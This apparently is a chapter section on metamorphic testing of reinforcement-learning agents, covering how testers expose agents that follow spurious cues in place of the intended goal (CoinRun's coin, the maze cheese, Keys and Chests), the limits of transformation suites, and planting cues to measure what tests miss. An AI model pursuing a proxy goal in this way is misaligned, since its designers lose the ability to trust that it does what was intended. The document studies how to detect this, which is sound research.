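Tosch and colleagues ran a test much like this with Toybox, their rewrite of Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The researchers named no cue. They wrote down three things that an agent should be able to do if it had learned the game:

- remove any single brick quickly when it is the only one left
- return the ball whatever its starting angle
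- finish a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets trapped above the bricks and destroys many of them.

The researchers tested two agents, one trained for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. A player wins by clearing two identical walls worth 432 points each, and the agents averaged 407 and 777 points, so both were competent. The researchers ran each test 30 times for every brick or angle, giving the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play each time.

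The test with a single brick in effect moves the goal to every position in the wall. The median time to hit the brick ranged from about 20 to about 400 steps with no obvious pattern, although Tosch and colleagues had expected some symmetry across the bricks. The agent with more training was quick at many more positions, but the slowest ones took just as long.

In the tunnel test, the researchers removed all but one brick from a column and measured how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick, repeating this for every brick. Both agents sent the ball to the same few places regardless of where the tunnel was. The agent with less training favoured the right-hand side of the screen, and the other favoured the centre column. Other researchers had speculated that agents learn to dig tunnels on purpose, but these two evidently had not learned this in general.

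The agents did well with unusual starting angles. The better-trained agent cleared the whole wall at least once from every angle except horizontal, which leaves the ball bouncing from side to side forever. It had more trouble with vertical launches, where it sometimes kept the ball bouncing straight up and down in the middle and made no progress.

The testers found a fixed habit they hadn't suspected, but didn't find its cause. They suggest that the agents may have memorized a sequence of actions, or learned only to keep the ball in play. Another possibility is that the agents had rarely seen certain bricks left until last. The expected symmetry was also only a rough guide. Breakout treats left and right alike if the launch favours neither side, but a brick in the top row need not be as easy to hit as one at the bottom. There was also only one agent for each length of training, so the preference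 for the right or the centre could have come from the amount of training or from chance.

### Where other transformations come from

Not every cue concerns the goal's position, so a tester needs other transformations. These can come from several sources, which require different kinds of knowledge.

| Source | What the designer has to know or supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of the rules | the physics and the controls | the game is not quite symmetrical |
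| Variables that the reward never reads | the code for rewards, movement and endings | the variable matters in some other way |
| The generator's source code | which line sets which feature | a later line puts the goal back in its usual place |
| A causal graph | what should influence what | the graph has a missing or extra arrow |
| An automatic search for relations | examples of correct behaviour | the search accepts existing faults as correct |
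| A language model | a written description of the task | the proposed relation is plausible but false |
| Rules mined from the policy | named features and the symmetries between them | the agent follows the cue in all directions alike |
| A search for high regret | the best possible return in each level | the estimate of that return is poor |

The reward code is a natural place to start looking for incidental variables, because it is the most exact specification available. But a variable it never reads can still determine whether the level is solvable. In a maze by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese normally lies on a dish, and only reaching the cheese earns a reward. The episode ends as soon as the mouse touches either object, so if a tester moves the dish into the only corridor that leads to the cheese, no policy can succeed. The tester therefore also has to check the rules for movement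 and for ending an episode. If none of this code reads a variable, changing that variable affects only how the level looks.

Reading the generator's own code gives the most complete list of things to vary. Here is the toy generator, with what the tester should do to each line:

```
walls  = maze(stream(seed, "walls"))      # draw again
start  = pick(stream(seed, "start"))      # draw again
goal   = farthest_dead_end(walls, start)  # replace with a uniform draw
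colour = GREY                             # replace with a uniform draw
```

The tester makes a new draw on each line that already uses chance and replaces each fixed rule or constant with a random value, without having to judge which line is suspicious. This procedure is more useful in a generator with thousands of lines, where a regularity may result from several functions together, than in a program this short, where anyone who reads the third line will see the cue.

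Changing one line of the program at a time can change every level and still leave the cue intact. If the tester draws new walls and then lets the rest of the program run, the third line puts the goal in the farthest dead end of the new maze. To break the cue, the tester has to set the goal's position directly and stop the program from recomputing it.

A language model can help identify which parameters to vary. Gross and colleagues connected Gimitest to GPT-4, which read the source code of Cart Pole, extracted parameters such as gravity, cart mass and pole length, and generated tests with different values. All of these affect how the pole moves, so an agent should react to them, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do in response.

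### Causal graphs

Clark, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic Testing with Causal Graphs*, turn that decision into a drawing. The designer draws a node for each input and each observable result, and an arrow from x to y if x should directly affect y. A program then goes through every pair of nodes in which y is not an input:

1. It works out which other variables it must hold fixed to isolate the effect of x on y.
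2. It generates a random source test.
3. It makes a follow-up test by giving x a new random value.
4. If the graph has an arrow from x to y, it expects y to change. If not, it expects y to stay the same.

In causality research, setting x directly instead of letting the program compute it is called an intervention. It removes the arrows that lead into x in the causal graph, and so avoids the problem with the third line of the toy generator.

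For CoinRun, the inputs might be the sky, the coin's position and the obstacles, and the result might be where the character ends up. The coin's position should affect the result, but the sky should not. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end passes the sky test and fails the coin test, because moving the coin doesn't change where it ends up. A tester would miss the agent's reliance on this cue by checking only that incidental changes have no effect, without also checking that relevant changes do.

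The method catches every missing or extra influence in a program if the graph is correct and any change in a cause changes its effect. Neither condition usually holds, so Clark and colleagues measured how the method performs without them. They generated 1,440 random graphs with matching programs, then added or removed influences in the programs as artificial faults.

When the graph was correct but the programs had many conditional branches, one test per relation caught 68 percent of the faults in the most complex programs and 97 percent in the simplest. Ten tests per relation caught 98 percent in the most complex programs. Errors in the graph lowered the detection rate roughly in proportion to their number. Leaving out a real arrow did more harm than adding a false one, because with an arrow missing, the program failed to hold the right variables fixed.

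Drawing an arrow whenever in doubt would be a mistake when the goal is to find cues. An arrow from the end wall to the character's destination means that the wall should influence the destination, so the program would treat a response to the wall as the agent's expected behavior.

The researchers also tried the method on a real fault in a widely used Java library for mathematics. A function meant to compute the variance of part of a list used the whole list's weights in one step. They drew a graph from the documentation alone. It gave 18 relations, and the faulty version failed two. They had to write these tests by hand and add code to expose two intermediate results. Foster et al. (2025) describe later software for this kind of testing in *The Causal Testing Framework*, and point out that general-purpose packages for causal analysis don't support feedback over time. This matters for agents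 because each action changes what the agent observes next. A tester can avoid the problem by treating a whole episode as a single step.

### Relations that programs propose

A search program can look for relations without any drawing. *GenMorph* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) does this for Java functions. It changes the inputs in standard ways, such as swapping two of them or adding a constant, and records the outputs of the original function and of deliberately damaged copies. It then evolves formulas that the original satisfies and the damaged copies violate. For a function that computes powers, it found that lowering the exponent by one divides the result by the base. For 18 of 23 functions, the relations it found caught more than 20 percent of new artificial faults on average, and for 10 of those functions they caught more than half.

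Ayerdi and colleagues treat the function's current behavior as correct and warn that a person may need to check the relations against its intended behavior. For agents, this has the same drawback as fitted thresholds. If the tool were run on a CoinRun agent that always runs right, it could accept the relation "moving the coin does not change where the episode ends". The output could still be useful to a person who reads it as a description of the agent, because anyone who knows the task would see at once that this relation should be false.

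Language models can avoid this problem by starting from a description of the task instead of the agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues list systems that derive relations from user manuals, requirements, tax law and existing tests. However, the proposed relations need checking. In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024), three practitioners reviewed 64 relations proposed by ChatGPT and found 49 understandable. The code the model wrote from relations sometimes called functions that didn't exist. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), GPT-4 gave its own relations for basic computational functions full marks for correctness, but human experts gave them lower marks.

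These models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes a system for testing simulation models in which one language model drafts relations from the specification and a stronger one revises them. A more capable model may still make the same assumptions as the generator's author, particularly if a language model also wrote the generator. For example, it may leave out the level's left-to-right direction when asked which features of a platform game are incidental.

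Gross and colleagues complain more generally that relations for a system are easy to find, but many of them test something trivial or are too loose to reveal a fault. A long list of proposed relations is therefore not evidence of a thorough test.

### Rules taken from the agent

The Pac-Man experiments of Tappler and colleagues, described earlier, combine rules learned from the agent's behavior with symmetries, which are the only input the designer supplies. Their method, LEGIBLE, uses 600 episodes of the agent's play to estimate which features of the game most influence its choices. It then learns short if-then rules that match the agent's choices at least 90 percent of the time.

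This can expose odd dependencies that nobody named. The rule quoted earlier, about walls to the north, has two conditions, but one agent's related rules for two other directions had six and four conditions. Apparently, something irrelevant was affecting whether the agent avoided walls on those sides.

LEGIBLE needs a list of named features, 69 of them in the smaller mazes, and can't report a cue that isn't on the list. It also counts a rule as revealing a weakness only if enforcing the rotated versions raises the agent's score in ordinary levels. An agent that follows a perfect cue already scores as well as possible there, so LEGIBLE would probably not detect the weakness. A person who read the rules might, because if none of the rules for a CoinRun agent included the coin, that would be a strong hint that the agent was following something else.

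### Searching for levels where the agent falls short

Another approach is to search for levels in which the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of policy π in level θ is

regret(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ),

where V^R is the expected return for the intended goal, as before. In the toy maze, an agent that follows the farthest dead end has a regret of 0 when the goal is there and 1 when it is in any of the other seven. A search for high regret will thus lead to levels that separate the cue from the goal, although nobody has told it what the cue is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume no knowledge of the cue. They do assume that the reward is still right in unusual levels.

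They use the search for training and prove that it would work if it were perfect. If an agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the optimal return in any level, and can't be following a cue that would make it lose more.

In practice, the search has to find the revealing levels first. ACCEL stores levels with high regret and randomly edits them, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not create an exception to the cue, but they could make variants of an exception that the generator had already produced. With exact regret values, agents trained this way were robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception. This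 is good evidence that a search can find a cue on its own if the generator occasionally produces exceptions to it.

If the generator never breaks the pattern, the edits have to. One experiment used a sequence of 12 edits, the last of which could move the cheese to a random position. The search then filled its store with revealing levels, although the generator supplied none. In the corner maze, though, almost any random position for the cheese is already an exception, so the result is mostly due to that edit. Someone had to decide that the cheese was allowed to move, which is the same decision that goal redrawing requires.

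Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for levels with a low return, which doesn't require knowing the best possible score, but they mostly collected impossible levels. About 80 percent of the levels they stored had no solution, compared with 18 percent of the levels from the usual generator. Searching for high regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an impossible level is also zero.

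The weak point is computing the best possible return. In the corner maze it is γ^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest route to the cheese, and a standard algorithm finds d. In Keys and Chests, the researchers had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting things in each level. Most games don't allow this kind of calculation, so they also tried an estimate that uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training on random levels.

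The toy maze shows why the estimate is risky. An agent that always walks to the farthest dead end never finds a goal placed anywhere else. Its best and latest returns in such a level are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0. The search then discards the levels that would reveal this failure. A tester can avoid this by taking the best return from a planner, a person or a differently trained agent.

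### Did the testers suspect the cue first?

In the best-known demonstrations, the researchers knew the cue in advance, since they had planted most of the cues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the corner maze to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger, who wanted a task that might induce this kind of failure. They trace Keys and Chests to a proposal by Matthew Barnett in the same year. Langosco and colleagues later built both. The CoinRun experiment used a cue nobody had planted, but it too was about a known cue, the coin's position, from the start.

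For the maze with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues strengthened the cue. The agent observes the maze as a stack of grids, and they gave the cheese one grid and the dish six identical ones. With only one grid for the dish, even ordinary training produced fairly robust agents when the training levels included few exceptions.

These experiments were meant to show that agents can learn the wrong goal, and planting a cue is a sensible way to do that. They provide little direct evidence that testers can find cues they don't suspect. But one can still ask whether a standard transformation, chosen by a tester who didn't suspect the cue, would have exposed the same failures.

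| Demonstration | What the researchers knew | Transformation that needs no suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is always at the right-hand end | redraw the coin's position |
| Maze, cheese in the corner | they planted the cue | redraw the cheese's position |
| Maze, cheese on a dish | they planted and strengthened the cue | redraw the cheese's position and leave the dish |
| Keys and Chests | they planted the cue | redraw the numbers of keys and chests |
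| Maze, yellow line | they planted the cue | recolour the line |
| Toybox Breakout | they named no cue | leave each brick in turn as the last one |

Redrawing the goal would have been enough in half of these cases. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues ran essentially this test, so they would have found the same result if they had moved the coin as a routine check. The yellow line is less clear, because the designer must first decide whether a red line still counts as the goal.

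Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a dependence on a single colour channel, which was a partial surprise. Routinely testing another colour would also have exposed it.

However, it is easy to name the right transformation once the cue is known. In a fairer trial, one team would plant cues in several generators, leave others unchanged, and give the trained agents to a second team that knows only the task descriptions. Counting the planted cues the second team found, and the cues it reported where there were none, would show how well these methods work when testers don't already suspect a particular cue.

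## What a set of transformations cannot detect

A tester can run dozens of transformations on thousands of levels and still learn nothing about a cue if every transformation moves it along with the goal, because the cue still points to the goal in each changed level.

### The limit and its proof

As in the toy maze, let A be the policy that goes to the goal and B the policy that follows the cue. Let Θ be the set of all levels in which A and B behave identically, whether or not the generator can produce those levels. Assume that

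- every source level is in Θ, and
- if a level θ is in Θ, then t(θ) is also in Θ, for every transformation t that the tester uses.

Then B passes every test that A passes, including tests that apply several transformations in a row.

A source level θ is in Θ, so t₁(θ) is in Θ, and so is t₂(t₁(θ)), and so on for any sequence of transformations. A and B therefore behave identically in every level of every test. A metamorphic relation concerns only inputs and outputs, so it holds for B exactly when it holds for A.

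The proof holds for any relation the tester chooses. The tester can compare whole paths instead of end states, tighten the thresholds or run a million more levels, and B will still pass whenever A does. If the game involves chance, A and B have to produce each possible episode with the same probability. Any statistical test is then as likely to fail one as the other.

In the toy generator, rotating or mirroring a maze leaves every walking distance unchanged, so the goal is still in the farthest dead end. A square maze has eight orientations, counting the original, so 25 mazes give 200 episodes, and B finds the goal in all of them. In the earlier test, which places the goal in each dead end in turn, B finds it in only 25 episodes.

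If the tester who relied on rotations found no violations in 300 rotated mazes, they could correctly use the rule of three to put the violation rate below about 1 percent. This reassuring figure would apply only to rotated mazes.

Rotation does expose other cues. If the generator always puts the goal in the dead end nearest the top right corner, a half turn moves the goal to the bottom left, but an agent that learned this cue still heads for the top right. We can therefore call a transformation blind or sensitive only with respect to a specific cue.

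### Four known cues and four kinds of change

The table covers four kinds of change to the four cues that Langosco and colleagues demonstrated. Unless noted below, its entries are for an agent that follows the cue completely and a tester who checks whether success carries over.

| What the agent does | Mirroring | Redrawing the goal | Splitting the goal's features | Changing object counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
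| CoinRun: moves right | exposed | exposed | missed | missed |
| Maze: goes to the upper right corner | exposed, if the corner moves | exposed | missed | missed |
| Maze: goes to yellow things, not lines | missed | missed | exposed, if the split is the right one | missed |
| Keys and Chests: collects every key | missed | missed | missed | exposed, if the proportion changes |

Mirroring a CoinRun level puts the coin at the left-hand end, where an agent that always moves right never reaches it. (An agent that looks for the coin but never learned to run left would also fail.) In the corner maze, the result depends on the axis of reflection. A left-right flip moves the cheese to the upper left corner and exposes an agent that heads for the upper right corner regardless, but a flip about the diagonal through the upper right corner leaves the cheese where it was. Mirroring changes nothing relevant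 in the other two games, because the line stays yellow and the number of keys stays the same.

Redrawing the goal's position exposes both agents that rely on location. It misses the preference for yellow because the training levels already place the line randomly, and moving the line doesn't change its colour. Moving the keys and chests likewise leaves twice as many chests as keys. The 1/n result for redrawn goals covers only layout cues, so it doesn't apply to the goal's colour or the ratio of chests to keys.

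Splitting the goal's features means giving them to different objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line. The designer has to decide beforehand which object is the goal. In CoinRun, the corresponding change is to repaint or reshape the coin. An agent that ignores the coin could pass this test, because it will run to the right-hand end and take the coin anyway, while an agent that looks for coins could fail because it might not recognize the new one.

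The split also has to follow the features the agent uses, which may not be those a person would name. Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew their line and gem in all eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full. With shape as a fourth feature, that gives 16 objects, and a tester who compares only a yellow gem with a red line has tried two of them.

Even this finer split did not explain every agent's preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on mazes with plain black backgrounds and measured whether each preferred a green line or a red one. This preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Simple reliance on the green channel can't explain both preferences, because yellow is high in green and red has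 none.

Changing the number of objects exposes the key collector only if the ratio of keys to chests changes. Doubling both would still leave twice as many chests as keys. A relation that checks only whether the chests are opened can also miss the key collector, because an agent that first gathers every key may still open every chest. Langosco and colleagues point out that this detour lowers the discounted return, so the tester should compare returns or record the order in which the agent collects objects.

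In CoinRun, a tester could add a second coin halfway along the level. The agent may run past it and still succeed by taking the coin at the end. A tester who noticed the skipped coin would have found the cue, but only because the extra coin, like redrawing, puts a goal in a new place.

A test suite needs feature splitting, count changes and either mirroring or redrawing to expose all four agents. A suite that used only mirroring and redrawing would miss two of the agents, even with a hundred variants.

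### Cues that only a combination of changes exposes

An agent may also have a second cue to fall back on. Suppose the toy generator paints the goal's cell red, and an agent has learned to go to the red cell, or to the farthest dead end if no cell is red.

| Change | Where the agent goes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| remove the red paint | the farthest dead end, where the goal is | passes |
| redraw the goal, with its red cell | the red cell, where the goal is | passes |
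| both | the farthest dead end | fails in about seven mazes out of eight |

The proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when each transformation keeps the agent on target in every level of Θ, including levels that another transformation has changed. Removing the paint keeps the agent on target only while the goal is in the farthest dead end. The tester could also expose this agent with one change, by moving the goal and leaving the red paint behind, but they would have to think of the paint as separate from the goal.

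Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Ten changes that a tester can switch on or off give 10 single changes, 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets. A cheaper approach is pairwise coverage, which requires only that every pair of changes occurs together in some test. One test can cover many pairs at once, so for ten changes five follow-up levels are enough:

```
change    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
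level 1   x  x  x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .
level 2   x  x  x  .  .  .  x  x  x  .
level 3   x  .  .  x  x  .  x  x  .  x
level 4   .  x  .  x  .  x  x  .  x  x
level 5   .  .  x  .  x  x  .  x  x  x
```

Each change is on in three of the five levels, and no two are on in the same three. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so every pair of changes is on together in at least one level. Each change is also on in at least one level where any given other change is off. Both are off in the unchanged source level.

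Of the 120 possible triples of changes, 90 happen to be on together in at least one of the design's levels, but 30 never are, such as changes 1, 2 and 10. An agent with three interchangeable cues could therefore pass all five tests. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards agency, uses the same example of ten on/off settings and covers all the triples with 13 tests.

Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that testing small combinations of factors catches most faults. Kuhn's *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (2024) describes a study of 15 years of medical device recalls, in which a single factor caused 65 percent of the faults and one or two factors accounted for 96 percent. Across several other kinds of software, no known failure involved more than six variables. However, Kuhn also describes a self-driving accident with four factors: a white trailer, a brightly lit sky,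 the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road. Pairwise tests might not include that combination. It is also unclear whether trained agents follow the same pattern, since nobody has counted how many interchangeable cues an agent typically learns.

Testers could also try to predict the results of larger combinations from those of smaller ones. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) does this for image and text classifiers. With three kinds of distortion at six strengths each, counting zero, there are 216 combinations, of which one has no distortion, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. Distortions may not act independently, so the success rate for a pair can't be assumed to be the product of the two single rates, such as 0.72 for rates of 0.9 and 0.8. Arif and colleagues therefore ran all the single and double distortions and trained a statistical model on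 the results. Averaged over groups of combinations, the model's estimates were typically within 7 percentage points of the true success rate, though the largest error was about 11 points in the group with the strongest triple distortions. The method reduced computation by 60 to 80 percent.

Such a model works when performance declines gradually. An agent that can use any one of three cues succeeds in every test that breaks only one or two of them, so a model trained on those tests would predict success when all three are broken. In the toy maze, its actual success rate would be 12.5 percent.

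Combining changes has other drawbacks. Each of the five levels above contains six changes, so it is more likely to be unsolvable or unfamiliar than a level with one change. If the agent fails, the tester has to switch the changes off one at a time to find out which mattered. And if all ten changes keep the cue and the goal together in every level of Θ, the agent passes all 1,023 combinations.

### Planting cues to measure what a suite misses

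The trial suggested earlier, in which one team plants cues and another looks for them, can also measure how much a particular suite misses. It adapts mutation testing, in which software engineers put faults into copies of a program, called mutants, and count how many the tests detect.

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) apply mutation testing to reinforcement learning. They collected 2,787 forum posts and code-repository entries, sorted the faults programmers described in them, and derived 15 ways to plant similar faults. Their tool implements eight of these, such as training for too few steps or using an unsuitable discount factor.

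For each fault, ten pairs of agents are trained, each with one normal and one faulty agent that start from the same random seed. A set of tests detects the fault in a pair if the faulty agent fails significantly more often than the normal one. With 50 test levels, for example, the tests would detect the fault if the normal agent succeeded on 49 and the faulty agent on 42 (p ≈ 0.03). The mutation score is the share of pairs in which the tests detect the fault, averaged over the planted faults.

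Thomas and colleagues checked whether the score reflects test quality by comparing an easy set of tests with a hard one. The easy set contained the starting positions in which the normal agent had been most firmly in control, and the hard set contained those that a neural network predicted would cause failures. For one training algorithm in Lunar Lander, the easy tests scored 0.08 and the hard ones 0.73. For one algorithm in Cart Pole, the scores were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.71, because the agent was so weak that even easy tests revealed the faults.

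None of the eight planted faults is a regularity in the levels. The closest of the 15 is making every episode start from the same state, which the tool doesn't implement. To plant cues, a tester therefore has to edit the generator:

1. Write a version of the generator without known cues, and train ten control agents on it.
2. For each cue, make a version that contains it and train ten more agents.
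3. Check that these agents succeed in levels with the cue and fail in levels where the cue and the goal point to different places. Set aside any agent that didn't learn the cue.
4. Give the remaining agents and the controls to someone who doesn't know which is which, and have them run the suite.
5. Count the cues that the suite exposes, and the false alarms on the control agents.

The third step differs from the procedure in μPRL, where Thomas and colleagues discard a fault as trivial if the faulty agent fails more than 90 percent of the training levels that the normal agent solves. In the toy maze, policy B fails 87.5 percent of the levels with randomly placed goals, so this filter would narrowly keep it. With 16 dead ends, B would fail 93.75 percent, and the filter would discard it. But B performs perfectly on the levels it trained on, so it isn't trivial to detect. The tester should judge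 triviality on levels that contain the cue.

A suite with only mirroring finds two of the four cues in the table. Adding redrawing finds no more cues, although it could double the number of violations. Testers should therefore count cues, not violations. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that policy tests in general should look for different kinds of fault instead of many similar crashes. Its search method groups test cases by how the agent behaves and keeps the one with the lowest reward in each group.

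A suite that finds all 20 planted cues could still miss up to 14 percent of real cues (with 95 percent confidence), even if the planted cues were a random sample of those that occur in real generators. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because people plant cues that they can describe and usually make them perfectly reliable. A natural cue may hold in only 90 percent of levels, or consist of several weak patterns that nobody would think to combine.

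*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) provides some evidence on how closely planted faults resemble real ones. It compares the test inputs that reveal 86 real faults in programs that train classifiers with those that reveal artificial faults planted in the corrected versions. Suppose 10 inputs reveal a planted fault, 30 reveal the real one, and 6 reveal both. The coupling is 0.6, because 6 of the 10 inputs that reveal the planted fault also reveal the real one. The overlap is about 0.18, because 6 of the 34 inputs that reveal either fault reveal both.

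Ahmed and colleagues found similar numbers. The best kinds of planted fault had a median coupling of about 0.60, and for faults planted before training the median overlap was between about 0.15 and 0.25. So a test that catches the planted fault has a fair chance of catching the real one, but it may miss most of the ways the real fault shows up.

Faults planted before training resembled the real faults more closely than damage to a trained network did, which is a reason to plant cues in the generator and train new agents. But the resemblance was weaker for faults in the training data, and a cue is a fault of that kind. Many of the real faults also combined several mistakes, whereas the tool that planted faults before training made one change at a time. These results come from classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to agents.

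A tester can make planted cues more realistic by varying how reliable they are, planting two interchangeable cues at once, and including natural cues such as the position of CoinRun's coin. Someone other than the suite's designer should choose the cues, because the designer would tend to plant cues that the suite can detect.

### Training on the transformations

Once a transformation has exposed a cue, the designer has good reason to add the changed levels to the training set. The purpose of testing is to get a better agent, and this remedy can work very well, as it did in CoinRun with only 2 percent of the coins moved. It also seems wasteful to leave a change out of training when the designer knows it would prevent a fault.

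Repainting levels is a much weaker test once the designer has trained the agent on repainted levels, because the test then only compares performance on new seeds from a larger generator. A pass shows that the agent can handle the kind of variation it trained on. If the agent had never trained on repainted levels, a pass would have shown that it ignored the background even though nothing in training forced it to, which is also weak evidence that it ignores other irrelevant things.

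Redrawing the goal remains more useful than most transformations because the 1/n result holds for every policy, even one trained on millions of redrawn levels. A score well above the baseline in new layouts therefore still shows that the agent is using something that moves with the goal.

But the code that redraws the goal can have regularities of its own. If it places goals only in dead ends, the agent may learn never to look for a goal in a corridor, and a test that uses the same code will not reveal this. The agent may also go to the red paint that moves with the goal.

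Blüml and colleagues see a similar risk that agents will overfit to the variations in their collection of modified Atari games as it becomes popular. They also believe that if an agent trained only on the original games solves enough variations, it is probably pursuing the intended goal. Solving the variations doesn't support that conclusion if the agent has trained on them.

Retraining also produces a new agent, which may have picked up a different cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Changing the training levels can also shift preferences. When they replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones in both training and testing, many more agents chose a red line over a yellow gem. So after adding a transformation to training, the designer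 has to repeat all the tests, including those the previous agent passed.

These are reasons to hold back whole kinds of transformation for testing. Training on half the redrawn levels and testing on the other half would give a test with little independence from the training. A designer could instead train on mirrored levels and redrawn goals, and keep feature splitting and count changes for testing. In the four cases above, that would remove the two location cues and leave tests for the other two.

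The disadvantage of holding changes back from training is that the agent keeps any fault that only training on them would have prevented. If the tests reveal such a fault, the designer can train on those changes too, but then needs new ones for testing. Choosing the best of many training runs by their scores on the held-back tests also makes those tests less reliable, though more gradually, because the best run may have scored well partly by luck.

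A designer could also train a final version on everything just before deploying the agent. That version may well be the best, but no independent test would be left to check it.
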